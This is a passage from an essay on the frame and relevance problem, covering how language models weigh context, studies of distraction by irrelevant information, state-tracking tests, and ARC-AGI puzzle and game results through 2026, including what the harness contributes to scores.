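Before training, the matrices contain random numbers, so the weights are meaningless. Training gives the model a stretch of text and adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Suppose the text is "The chilli was hot, so she reached for the", and the next word is "milk". If the model gives "milk" a probability of 1 percent, its error is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. At 50 percent, the error is about 0.7.

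The training procedure calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the error, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. If "milk" becomes more probable when "hot" gives more weight to "chilli", the procedure changes the matrices to increase that weight. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

During pretraining, a token counts as relevant to the extent that it helps to predict what comes next, so nobody has to mark "chilli" as relevant. Relevance in this sense differs from relevance to someone's purpose, but the two overlap a lot because people mostly write about what matters to them. For example, a story in which someone smells gas is more likely to mention the windows next than the wallpaper. Further training then rewards useful or correct answers, which brings the weights closer to what users want.

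Training also stores background knowledge in the parameters, such as the fact that people drink milk after eating spicy food. The model puts each token through the same series of calculations rather than searching through a list of such facts, and the amount of work depends on the size of the model and the length of the text. A great deal of knowledge can therefore affect a result without the exhaustive search that Fodor thought a computation would need. Training is like arranging the shelves of Chow's bookcase.

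### Context, retrieval and reasoning

Attention covers only the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. A fact that is in neither the window nor the parameters can't affect the answer. Windows have become much longer. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lost in the Noise* that Google's Gemini 1.5 could take in a million tokens and find a planted sentence almost every time. But finding a planted sentence is easier than working out which of a million tokens bear on a problem, and Lee, Jo and colleagues note that adding text indiscriminately makes models perform worse.

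A person or a program therefore has to choose what goes into the window. Often a person pastes in the right document. Many systems use retrieval, in which a separate program searches a large collection and adds the passages that best match the question. The best matches can still leave out what matters. For example, a search about the beer in your friend's fridge could miss the football result.

Step-by-step reasoning can help with this. The model writes out intermediate thoughts before it answers, and its attention then covers them along with the rest of the text. It might write that your friend drinks too much whenever his team wins, and then search for the score. Shanahan and Baars's global workspace would work in much the same way. But a bad thought also stays in the text and can influence everything the model writes after it.

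### Dreyfus on neural networks

Neural networks are older than most of the symbolic systems that Dreyfus attacked. In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, simple networks that learned to sort patterns. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a book proving that a one-layer perceptron would need an impractical number of parts to do certain simple things, such as tell whether the number of points in an image was odd or even. The proofs didn't apply to networks with more layers, but most researchers behaved as if they did, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that the AI field had given up on neural networks by 1970.

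When networks came back in the 1980s, the brothers welcomed them. They thought symbolic AI was failing because it assumed that every subject has a theory of basic features and principles that somebody could write down. A network doesn't need one. When researchers examined a network that had learned family relationships, most of its internal units didn't correspond to any feature that people use. So networks might show that people, too, act intelligently without a theory of the world. But the brothers were not optimistic, and wrote that networks might just be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

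Their objection was that to generalise, a network has to treat new cases like old cases of the same type, but somebody has to decide what counts as the same type. Asked for the next number after 2, 4, 8, most people would say 16, because the numbers double. Someone who says 14 has also found a pattern, since the gaps could be 2, 4 and 6. A network that answers 14 has therefore generalised, but in a way that most people wouldn't.

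A designer could prevent this by building the network so that it can learn only certain patterns. Dreyfus and Dreyfus replied that the network would then display the designer's intelligence and would have no common sense to help it in other contexts. They thought a network might need the size and structure of a human brain to share our sense of what is reasonable. If it was to learn from its own experience, it would also have to have our needs, desires and emotions, and a body like ours that could get hurt.

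This leaves out the possibility that a network could learn what is reasonable from a vast body of human writing. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that the design and the training procedure must still supply some bias, but that bias can be very general and contain nothing about cups or chilli. The text supplies the more specific knowledge, much as the record of grandmasters' games did for Deep Blue. A language model can't be burned, but it can warn you about steam because it has trained on the words of millions of people who can be.

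The claim about bodies therefore looks too strong, at least for tasks in words. The warning about odd generalisation has held up better. Text is a poor guide to things too obvious to write down, as Lenat found, and a model may learn a pattern that fits nearly all of its training text but differs from the one people use.

### Whether the problem returns in networks

The philosophers Horgan and Tienson suggested that a network, treated as a dynamical system, might solve problems like the frame problem in a way that no classical program could. Haselager and Van Rappard (1998), in *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, disagreed. They considered intrinsic representations, whose own structure makes the right consequences follow. In a scale model of a kitchen, for example, moving the model cup also moves the spoon inside it, without a stated rule about spoons.

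Neural networks looked promising for picking out what matters, because each of their representations is a pattern spread over many units. But Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that such patterns could hold large amounts of complicated, structured information, or that the small networks of the time would work at a realistic size. They concluded that the frame problem was "no less serious" for networks than for classical programs. Their doubt about size now looks wrong, since language models handle very long and complicated texts. That doesn't show that the models keep track of a situation's structure, but researchers can test whether they do.

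The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* lists networks among the alternatives Fodor rejected. He believed, roughly, that a network couldn't make the same thought matter a lot in one plan and very little in another, because what a unit does depends on its connections, which don't change from plan to plan. This was a reasonable worry about simple networks. Attention avoids the problem by calculating the weights afresh for each text. "No wind tomorrow" can get a large weight next to a plan to sail to Chicago and a small one next to a plan to drive, although the matrices are the same both times.

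Giving up classical computation doesn't solve the whole relevance problem, because parts of it are hard for any theory of the mind, as Samuels argued in 2010.

The Heideggerian objection also has a modern version. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) accept that attention imitates the web of relations through which people find things meaningful, and they think this explains why language models are so fluent. But they call the imitation "flat", because tokens relate only to other tokens, whereas a person's understanding also depends on time, mood and caring about things. Their main example is a request to explain how Galileo's lessons about the heavens influenced Aristotle. A model may supply an explanation, even though Aristotle died nearly nineteen centuries before Galileo was born.

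They add that the same model often gives the right dates if you ask when each man lived. This is a good example of the relevance problem because the model, like R1 with its bomb, has stored the facts it needs but doesn't use them when they matter.

It is weaker evidence for a permanent limit. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that the best models of 2025 were less likely to make this mistake, but attribute this to filters that hide the flaw without removing it. If correct answers don't count against their claim, it is hard to see what result could. They also say that a transformer can't decline to answer because it must always produce another token, but the next tokens can be "I don't know" or "Aristotle lived long before Galileo".

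*Machines of Meaning* (2024) argues that language models face a "prediction frame problem" because they can't go on learning after training, while language keeps changing. A model's parameters do normally stay fixed once training ends, but the model can still use a new word that someone defines in the context window. The limit is therefore mainly on how long it keeps what it learns. Once the definition drops out of the window, the model can no longer use it unless other software stores it and puts it back.

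Attention handles the computational question well for text that fits in the context window, because a model can weigh all of it quickly enough to be useful. Trained models also give weight to the right things much of the time, which suggests that the epistemological question has an answer, but that answer is held in billions of parameters that no one can read as a set of reasons. Someone who wanted a theory of relevance will feel that this only hides the problem, though the error rate will matter more to people who just want a machine that copes. When a person chooses the documents, that person has already solved part of the problem for the system.

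### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Freda Shi and colleagues gave language models primary-school arithmetic problems with one irrelevant sentence added. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now (24). The added sentence was about the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. The researchers varied whether the added sentence was on the same topic, shared names with the problem or contained a number of a similar size. With the standard prompts, no model could solve more than 18 percent of the problems it had originally solved with every kind of added sentence.

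In *GSM-Symbolic*, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) also added irrelevant details to math problems, but chose ones that seem to matter. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Adding such details lowered accuracy by up to 65 percent, and by 17.5 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering.

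Dreyfus and Dreyfus warned about this. In most textbook problems every number has a use, and "but five of them" usually comes before a subtraction, so a model that uses every number has learned a pattern that fits its training text. People can pick up the same habit. In a French experiment from around 1980, researchers told young schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children calculated an answer from the two numbers.

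Researchers have since built many more tests of this kind. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) lists several and cites work attributing the failures to a shallow dependence on particular words. It also mentions one remedy, prompting the model to check which sources it is relying on.

### Distraction in newer models

Lee and colleagues tested distraction on a larger scale. They took eleven existing sets of problems, including competition mathematics, questions that require several documents, and customer-service tasks in which the model uses software tools. Each problem appeared on its own, with an irrelevant document, with an irrelevant chat history, or with a passage that an AI had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are some of the scores, in percent, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025:

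| Task | Nothing added | Irrelevant document | Irrelevant chat | Look-alike passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Questions across several documents | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| Retail customer service | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Average of all eleven sets | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

An irrelevant document lowered scores only modestly, and mathematics scores held up fairly well throughout. The look-alike passages lowered scores much more on tasks that depend on picking the right source. A person would also find these passages harder to ignore than random text, but no people took the test for comparison.

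Lee and colleagues emphasise drops of up to 80 percent, which makes the problem sound worse than it is. That figure comes from a small model and depends on their use of the harmonic mean, an average that a single very low score can drag down. The small model's retail score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. An ordinary average of the same eleven scores still shows large drops, about 45 percent for the small model and 29 percent instead of 38 for Gemini with look-alikes.

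In the tests with distractors, accuracy fell as models wrote longer chains of thought. This may be partly because models write more when a problem is hard, but the attention weights suggest that the distractors also contributed. Models gave the distracting tokens a disproportionate share of the weight, especially when they went on to answer wrongly. Giving the models tools such as a search program and a calculator raised scores on problems without distractors but lowered them on problems with them. Misleading ideas from one step came back in later steps, and the models relied on whatever the tools returned.

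Two other studies support the same conclusion. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools. In most settings, noise hurt models that reason at length more than models that don't, and the reasoning models sometimes produced explanations that made the noise seem sensible. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text. One base model kept 92.1 percent of its normal performance when distracting content was added to the images, while versions of it with extra training in reasoning kept between 84.4 and 90.3 percent. Blurring and similar damage to the images produced almost no such gap, so the reasoning versions could see about as well but were more easily misled by distracting content.

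Step-by-step reasoning lets a model reach a fact that is only indirectly connected to the question, but it also gives the model more chances to use irrelevant information.

Training can reduce the problem. Lee and colleagues rewarded a small model for picking out the helpful information as well as for answering correctly. With an irrelevant document present, its average score rose from 35.7 to 55.5, compared with 38.1 when it was rewarded only for correct answers. With look-alike passages, the extra reward raised the score only from 31.5 to 33.4. Changing the prompt alone made little difference in either case.

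Even small models can usually ignore some kinds of irrelevant information. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested sixteen models small enough to run on a single graphics card. Each problem contained a four-step chain of rules, such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", mixed with up to 128 unrelated rules. Most models stayed accurate with 32 unrelated rules, and some made no mistakes with 128, but one fell to 65 percent accuracy with 64.

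The useless rules were easy to rule out because they shared no names with the useful ones. A model could find the right rules by matching names, which attention does very well. Matching names doesn't help in the kiwi problem, because the useless detail is about the same kiwis as the rest of the problem.

Islam and colleagues found that contradictions were much harder for the models. They gave the models a chain of rules that implied a conclusion, along with a statement that the conclusion was false, and counted "Indeterminate" as the right answer. Models without training in reasoning almost never gave that answer, and the reasoning models gave it only some of the time. But the instructions didn't tell the models to answer "Indeterminate" when the premises conflicted, so some models may have detected the conflict and still given another answer.

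None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. They show that distracting material remained a serious problem for the leading models of 2025 and the smaller models of 2026, and that the size of its effect depended heavily on how closely it resembled the task.

### A guide to the city

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test the philosophers' frame problem directly. The model has to act as a city guide, and the prompt lists ten things happening in the city, including children playing in a square, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, free ice cream at a shopping mall, train delays, and mimosa in full bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to identify which of the ten things affect the route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. The prompt then adds that the path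 near the café is closed and that the visitor also wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

Oka ran this prompt five times on each of twelve models and on a compressed version of one of them. Each answer could earn up to 60 points, ten for each of six qualities, such as picking out relevant information and adapting to the changes.

| Model | Average out of 60 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 53.6 |
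| GPT-4o | 47.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 |
| Phi-3 | 28.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 |
| Phi-3, compressed | 19.0 |
| TinyLlama v0.2 | 10.0 |
| TinyLlama v1.0 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 |
| Phi-1 | 0.0 |

The four large commercial models did far better than the small ones. Oka cautiously suggests that some models may be acquiring the capacities the problem requires. But GPT-4o, one of the models tested, scored the answers. The answers were labelled with numbers instead of names, but a model might still favour its own style. Four of the small models each gave the same answer in all five trials, so each model's five trials count as only one.

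The task itself is a bigger problem. The prompt contains no map and doesn't give the library's location, so nobody can check whether a route is good, and a model can score well by sounding sensible. The prompt also includes an instruction to sort ten listed facts into relevant and irrelevant ones, and R2D1 could have worked through a list that short. Dennett's robots had a harder problem because nobody had told them which facts to consider, and the candidates were endless. A high score on one prompt like this shows that a model can recognise that mimosa doesn't block a road. That has some value, since Phi-1 couldn't do it, but it is a small part of the relevance problem.

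### Keeping track of what changes

Other tests go back to the logical frame problem. A model reads a plain-English description of a small world and a list of actions, then has to work out what is true afterwards. In *ProRAC*, Wu and Liu (2025) tested GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, and DeepSeek-V3 on three collections of such problems, about stacking blocks, moving crates with trucks and hoists, and similar domains.

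They also tried a method of their own, ProRAC, which divides the work into steps:

1. The model extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question from the text.
2. For each action, a separate request gives the model the current state and a description of what the action requires and does. The model checks whether the action is possible and writes out the new state of every object.
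3. The model compares the question with the final state.

Unlike a program that works backwards through Reiter's axioms, ProRAC works forwards, one action at a time. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with ProRAC | DeepSeek-V3 alone | DeepSeek-V3 with ProRAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks: what is true at the end | 94.7 | 100 | 98.0 | 100 |
| Blocks: whether a plan reaches its goal | 88.7 | 100 | 95.6 | 100 |
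| "Mystery" domain: effects of actions | 45.5 | 91.3 | 52.2 | 100 |
| "Depots" domain: effects of actions | 79.1 | 90.7 | 81.4 | 86.1 |
| "Visitall" domain: tracking the whole state | 80.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| "Goldminer" domain: judging a list of actions | 90.0 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 70.0 |

The block problems had at most five actions, while some in the Mystery, Depots and Visitall domains had as many as nineteen. ProRAC usually raised scores, sometimes a great deal, but it sometimes lowered them. In Visitall the starting state lists every connection between places, and Wu and Liu think this detail made it harder for the models to extract and update the state. The smaller version of GPT-4o often did worse with ProRAC. The scores are also inexact, because one of the collections contained wrong answers. Wu and Liu corrected the ones they found but couldn't check every problem.

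The mistakes fell into three familiar types. Sometimes a model changed an object that the action didn't affect, or failed to change one that it did, which Wu and Liu connect with the frame problem. Sometimes a model missed an indirect effect, as in the ramification problem. When someone moved a block from on top of another to the table, the model recorded the first block's new place but not that the second now had nothing on it. And sometimes a model failed to recognize that an action's conditions were met, or added extra ones, which Wu and Liu connect with the qualification problem.

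This problem only partly resembles the original frame problem. A language model can handle the general idea that moving a block doesn't change its colour, but it doesn't apply the idea reliably. With ProRAC, the model rewrites the whole state after every action, and it can make a mistake on each fact it copies. Suppose a state contains 30 facts and the model copies each one correctly 99.9 percent of the time. Over nineteen actions it copies 570 facts, and the chance of getting them all right is 0.999⁵⁷⁰, or about 57 percent.

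A symbolic program using the sleeping dog strategy doesn't have this problem, because it changes only the records that the action is defined to affect. A language model that can run other software could leave the record-keeping to such a program, but the model would still have to infer that the spoon moves with the cup.

All of these problems are microworlds, and Wu and Liu call the domains "toy" ones. They wrote the action descriptions by hand, so the models didn't have to discover what could change a crate's position. Wu and Liu argue that a model that can't reliably handle such problems is even less likely to succeed in an open-ended setting. That is plausible for tasks that depend on exact records of many objects, but less so in general. People also lose track of long lists of moves, but they can still make tea in a stranger's kitchen. They can look to see whether the cup is still on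 the shelf, whereas the models in these tests had to work everything out from a description.

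## Tests on unfamiliar puzzles and games

Wu and Liu told their models what every action does. A test addresses the generality objection more directly if the solver has to work this out itself, in a setting nobody has described to it. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI series, which grew out of a proposal by the AI researcher François Chollet.

### Measuring how efficiently a system learns

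In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed judging a system by how efficiently it acquires new skills rather than by how well it performs a particular task. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, describes this as how quickly you can learn. Suppose two people play chess equally well, but one has played fifty games and the other fifty thousand. The first is the more efficient learner, and you would expect that person to do better at a game that is new to both.

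Deep Blue would score badly on this measure. It beat Kasparov, but it relied on chess knowledge that people had given it and couldn't have learned a different game. Chollet's measure gives little credit for work that people did beforehand, so it partly addresses Simon's point that people usually structure a problem before giving it to a solver.

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner needs some assumptions, so the tests have to take some for granted. The tests rely on what psychologists call core knowledge: objects hold together and persist, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The designers avoid words, numbers and recognisable pictures, so that wide reading should be little help.

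### Grid puzzles

A puzzle in the first test, ARC-AGI-1, consists of a few pairs of grids. Each grid is at most 30 by 30 cells and has up to ten colours. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In an invented puzzle of this type, each example shows a grid of green outlines on a black background, then the same grid with the black cells inside the outlines turned yellow. The solver must then complete a new grid in which one outline has a gap. If the rule is to fill enclosed areas, the broken outline should stay empty. Each puzzle also requires the solver to work out which features are relevant. The size, position and number of the outlines don't matter here, although in another puzzle they might.

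People take about 30 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Over the next few years developers made language models more than 10,000 times larger, but *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) puts the best score in early 2024 at about 34 percent.

Scores then rose quickly because of test-time training and the arrival of reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3. In test-time training, a network adjusts its parameters on the examples in the puzzle it is trying to solve. This method reached 53.5 percent in the 2024 competition. By early 2026 the best models had passed 96 percent.

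ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but requires more steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle. The top score in that year's competition was 24 percent, at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The Foundation came to doubt that the puzzles were still unfamiliar to the leading models. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think grids of numbers, without naming the test or explaining which number stood for which colour. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC-AGI does. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) takes this as strong evidence that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data. A developer could also get a model to invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The Foundation believes that something like this happened, intentionally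 or not. A model with that much practice may well solve a new puzzle, but that is weak evidence that it learns as efficiently as a person who has never seen this kind of puzzle.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo key and clicks on cells. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. The official prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what counts as winning.

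One game, tu93, takes place in a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to work out what the keys do, how to get around and what the combat rules are, and has to predict how the patrols will move. As in every ARC-AGI-3 game, the first level is an easy tutorial without words, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

The designers wanted each game to require new learning. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 tries. The public can play 25 of the games. Another 110 are private, with 55 used to test commercial models and 55 used in a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently.

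Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve all the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because this excludes everyone who got stuck, it is a higher standard than average human performance.

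To score a level, you divide the baseline by the number of actions the model took and square the result. If people needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the score is (10/100)², or 1 percent. Later levels also count for more, with a weight of one for the first level, two for the second and so on. This is how the scoring would work for an imaginary game with five levels:

| Level | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
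|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 4 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | did not finish | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to 7.06 and the weights to 15, so the model scores 7.06/15, or about 47 percent. Beating the baseline on a level earns a small bonus, but a model that misses the fifth level can't score more than 10/15, or 67 percent, for the game. The final score is the average across all games.

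This makes very low scores easier to interpret. A model that matches people on the first level of a five-level game but completes no others scores 1/15, or 6.7 percent. It would average 0.5 percent if it did this in about one game in thirteen and scored zero in the rest.

The score counts only actions in the game. It doesn't include reasoning between moves, which is unlimited, or training beforehand. The test therefore measures how much experience of a new game a player needs, which is only part of what Chollet wanted to measure.

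### From half a percent to 99.9 percent

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent on the private games, the highest of the leading models. A much simpler system had won a trial competition the year before with 12.58 percent, although on only three hidden games. It was a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture, and it mostly tried a great many actions to find a solution by chance.

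Newer models did little better at first. The Foundation examined 160 replays of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, along with the models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that both models scored below 1 percent and kept making the same kinds of errors. Bad luck and clumsy controls therefore don't fully explain their failures. The Foundation had already blamed early systems' weak results partly on how they explored, revised hypotheses and planned under uncertainty.

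In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI found this puzzling, because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives it two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent. The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

The Foundation published its next results on 4 December. They include a perfect score, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. These are the main scores of the year, in percent:

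| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

With its provider's harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the Foundation, which had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. The Foundation now thinks that once a leading model has learned how a game works, the model usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

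Astra cost much more per game than the human players did. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The Foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra had also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Human players bring years of experience too, as well as brains that evolved to deal with objects and other creatures. But Astra's result doesn't show that it would learn more efficiently than people if all prior experience were counted.

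Training on similar games may also explain part of the improvement. The Foundation warned in April that developers might generate large numbers of look-alikes, as it believes they did with the grid puzzles. The differences between the public and private games make such training less effective but don't rule it out.

### What the harness contributes

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. After each turn, it keeps only the notes in the model's visible reply and discards the model's private reasoning. The provider's harness keeps that reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long, a process called compaction.

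OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game called cd82 with these two settings switched on. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

The comparison is even clearer for GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested at six levels of reasoning effort. At the "high" setting, it scored 54.8 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's. Even at the "none" setting, it scored 96.7 percent with OpenAI's harness. Retaining its earlier work evidently mattered more than the amount of reasoning it did on each move.

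The 99.9 percent score seems the fairer measure of what current systems can do, even though it could be credited partly to the harness. The harness keeps the model's reasoning, but the people who took the test also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. Keeping that reasoning gives the model no information about guards or mazes, so it still has to discover how each game works. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies. The Foundation, which now publishes both scores, thinks that a future general system should be able to manage under the standard conditions too.

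Some harnesses instead supply strategies that people devised, so Lighthill's complaint that programs depend on their programmers' knowledge applies directly to them. Before the launch, the Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on other public games the researchers hadn't seen. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

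The Foundation released a harness that gets 100 percent on all the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a score on them can mean. This is a reason to be cautious about the result in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, where Zeng, Wang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99 percent. Their system doesn't replay moves, but when a game went badly, it had a second model play the game again and kept the better score.

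### Programs that models write for themselves

Astra's notes look like old-fashioned AI. In one game, it recorded that on turn 5 the player was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In another, it wrote a plan that listed, in order, which parts to extend, retract or shorten. It invented this shorthand for the games it was playing. The player's position and what the player is carrying are fluents, in McCarthy's sense, and the plan is a sequence of operators like those GPS used to solve the monkey-and-bananas problem.

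Astra worked out by playing which features of the screen to track and what changed them. By contrast, people decided what mattered in the monkey puzzle before GPS started work, and they also have to supply the fluents and causes for Reiter's axioms.

The Foundation also tried Astra with PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness in which it could write and run programs. For tu93, Astra began with a program for finding its way through the maze. It later added programs for combat, for predicting the patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened on the screen. The last of these addresses a weakness of Reiter's method, which can't detect that its list of causes is incomplete. If a patrol turns up where Astra's program didn't predict it, something is missing from the program. The human players had no such tools, not even scratch paper, so this result reflects the performance of Astra and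 its software together.

Other researchers have built systems around the same idea. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, describes an agent that works like this:

1. It writes a Python program that represents the rules of the game as it currently understands them.
2. It checks whether the program reproduces everything it has observed so far.
3. It rewrites the program to make it simpler.
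4. It tries out plans in the program before making a move in the game.

The agent got no information about particular games and started each one from scratch. With GPT-5.4, it scored 41.29 percent on the 25 public games and completed eight of them. GPT-5.4's official score had been 0.2 percent, though on the harder private games and with much less help.

A program that fits every past observation can still be wrong about the next one. A door that has opened ten times may stay shut on the eleventh because the player is carrying the wrong object. Preferring simpler programs helps, for much the same reason we prefer "green" to "grue", but it doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out that a model of an unknown game generally can't be fully verified. It also raises the possibility that a capable agent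 might not need a permanent program, and could instead keep its hypothesis in ordinary words and write small programs only when it needs them.

The 2026 competition entries had to run on limited hardware without internet access, so they could not use the largest commercial models. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25 percent, up from 24 percent the year before, and three other teams passed 85 percent. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent.

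*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the strongest entries, which used an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the hardware. For each grid puzzle, several agents independently wrote programs to turn each input grid into its output grid and tested them on the examples. Another agent then inspected their solutions and revised the answers. For the games, the agent tried a few actions at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It didn't train on the test games, so everything it learned about them was in its files and context window.

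This entry scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on the one for ARC-AGI-3. Separate private results decided the prizes. The ARC-AGI-3 run took nine hours on a single graphics card. This is evidence against the claim that generality needs more computation than anyone could supply, at least for learning small games, although the nine hours don't include training the model. Frieder attributes the scores to the combined effect of many design and training choices.

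AlexNot is a recent test of the symbolic approach that uses no neural network. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe how it searches for short programs that account for the examples in a puzzle. It keeps the better candidates, varies them and tries again, helped by built-in pattern-matchers for features such as shapes and symmetry. AlexNot solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, with each puzzle taking 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costing less than a hundredth of a cent.

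That score is far below 91 percent, but few people would have expected a purely symbolic program to do so well. AlexNot finds a new rule for each puzzle, though its builders chose the pattern-matchers that guide its search. When Case and Danger combined it with the neural system that had won in 2025, the two together scored 31.53 percent. They argue that the two approaches work better together than separately, and they don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

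A network can beat AlexNot's score without being trained on language. Faisal mentions one with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

The most successful systems whose methods are known are both learned and symbolic: a trained network proposes the rules, and ordinary software runs them exactly, so the model doesn't have to copy every fact correctly from one step to the next. This design is consistent with Dreyfus's argument that rules can't capture how people recognise what matters, because the network does the recognising. But it counts against his broader claim about digital computers, and it makes whether a system is symbolic or neural a less useful question than in 1990.

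### Unfamiliar but closed

In ARC-AGI-3, the terms of the problem are hidden from the player but already settled. Someone starting tu93 doesn't know the goal, which the designers chose in advance. The player has at most seven kinds of move, and nearly all the relevant facts are in a grid of 4,096 cells or in the record of earlier turns. The software ends the level when the player has won. In the stranger's kitchen, by contrast, nobody has decided in advance whether "tea" includes peppermint, and no signal appears when the host is satisfied.

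The Foundation describes the games as tightly bounded, with "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals", and accepts that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. When it launched the test, it said that beating the test would not prove that a system had general intelligence. In September it called Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but repeated that it wasn't claiming Astra was generally intelligent.

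Even so, the result rules out some versions of the claim that current systems lack generality. In April 2026, scores below 1 percent on games that ordinary people finished in a few minutes supported the view that machines could solve only the types of problem they had trained on. The Foundation wrote at the time that models' ability to reason was tied to what they already knew about a subject. By December, three companies had models that scored above 80 percent in at least one of the two harnesses, on games designed to make prior knowledge as useless as possible. The models still had the advantage of exact feedback, since a game always makes it clear when a level is complete.

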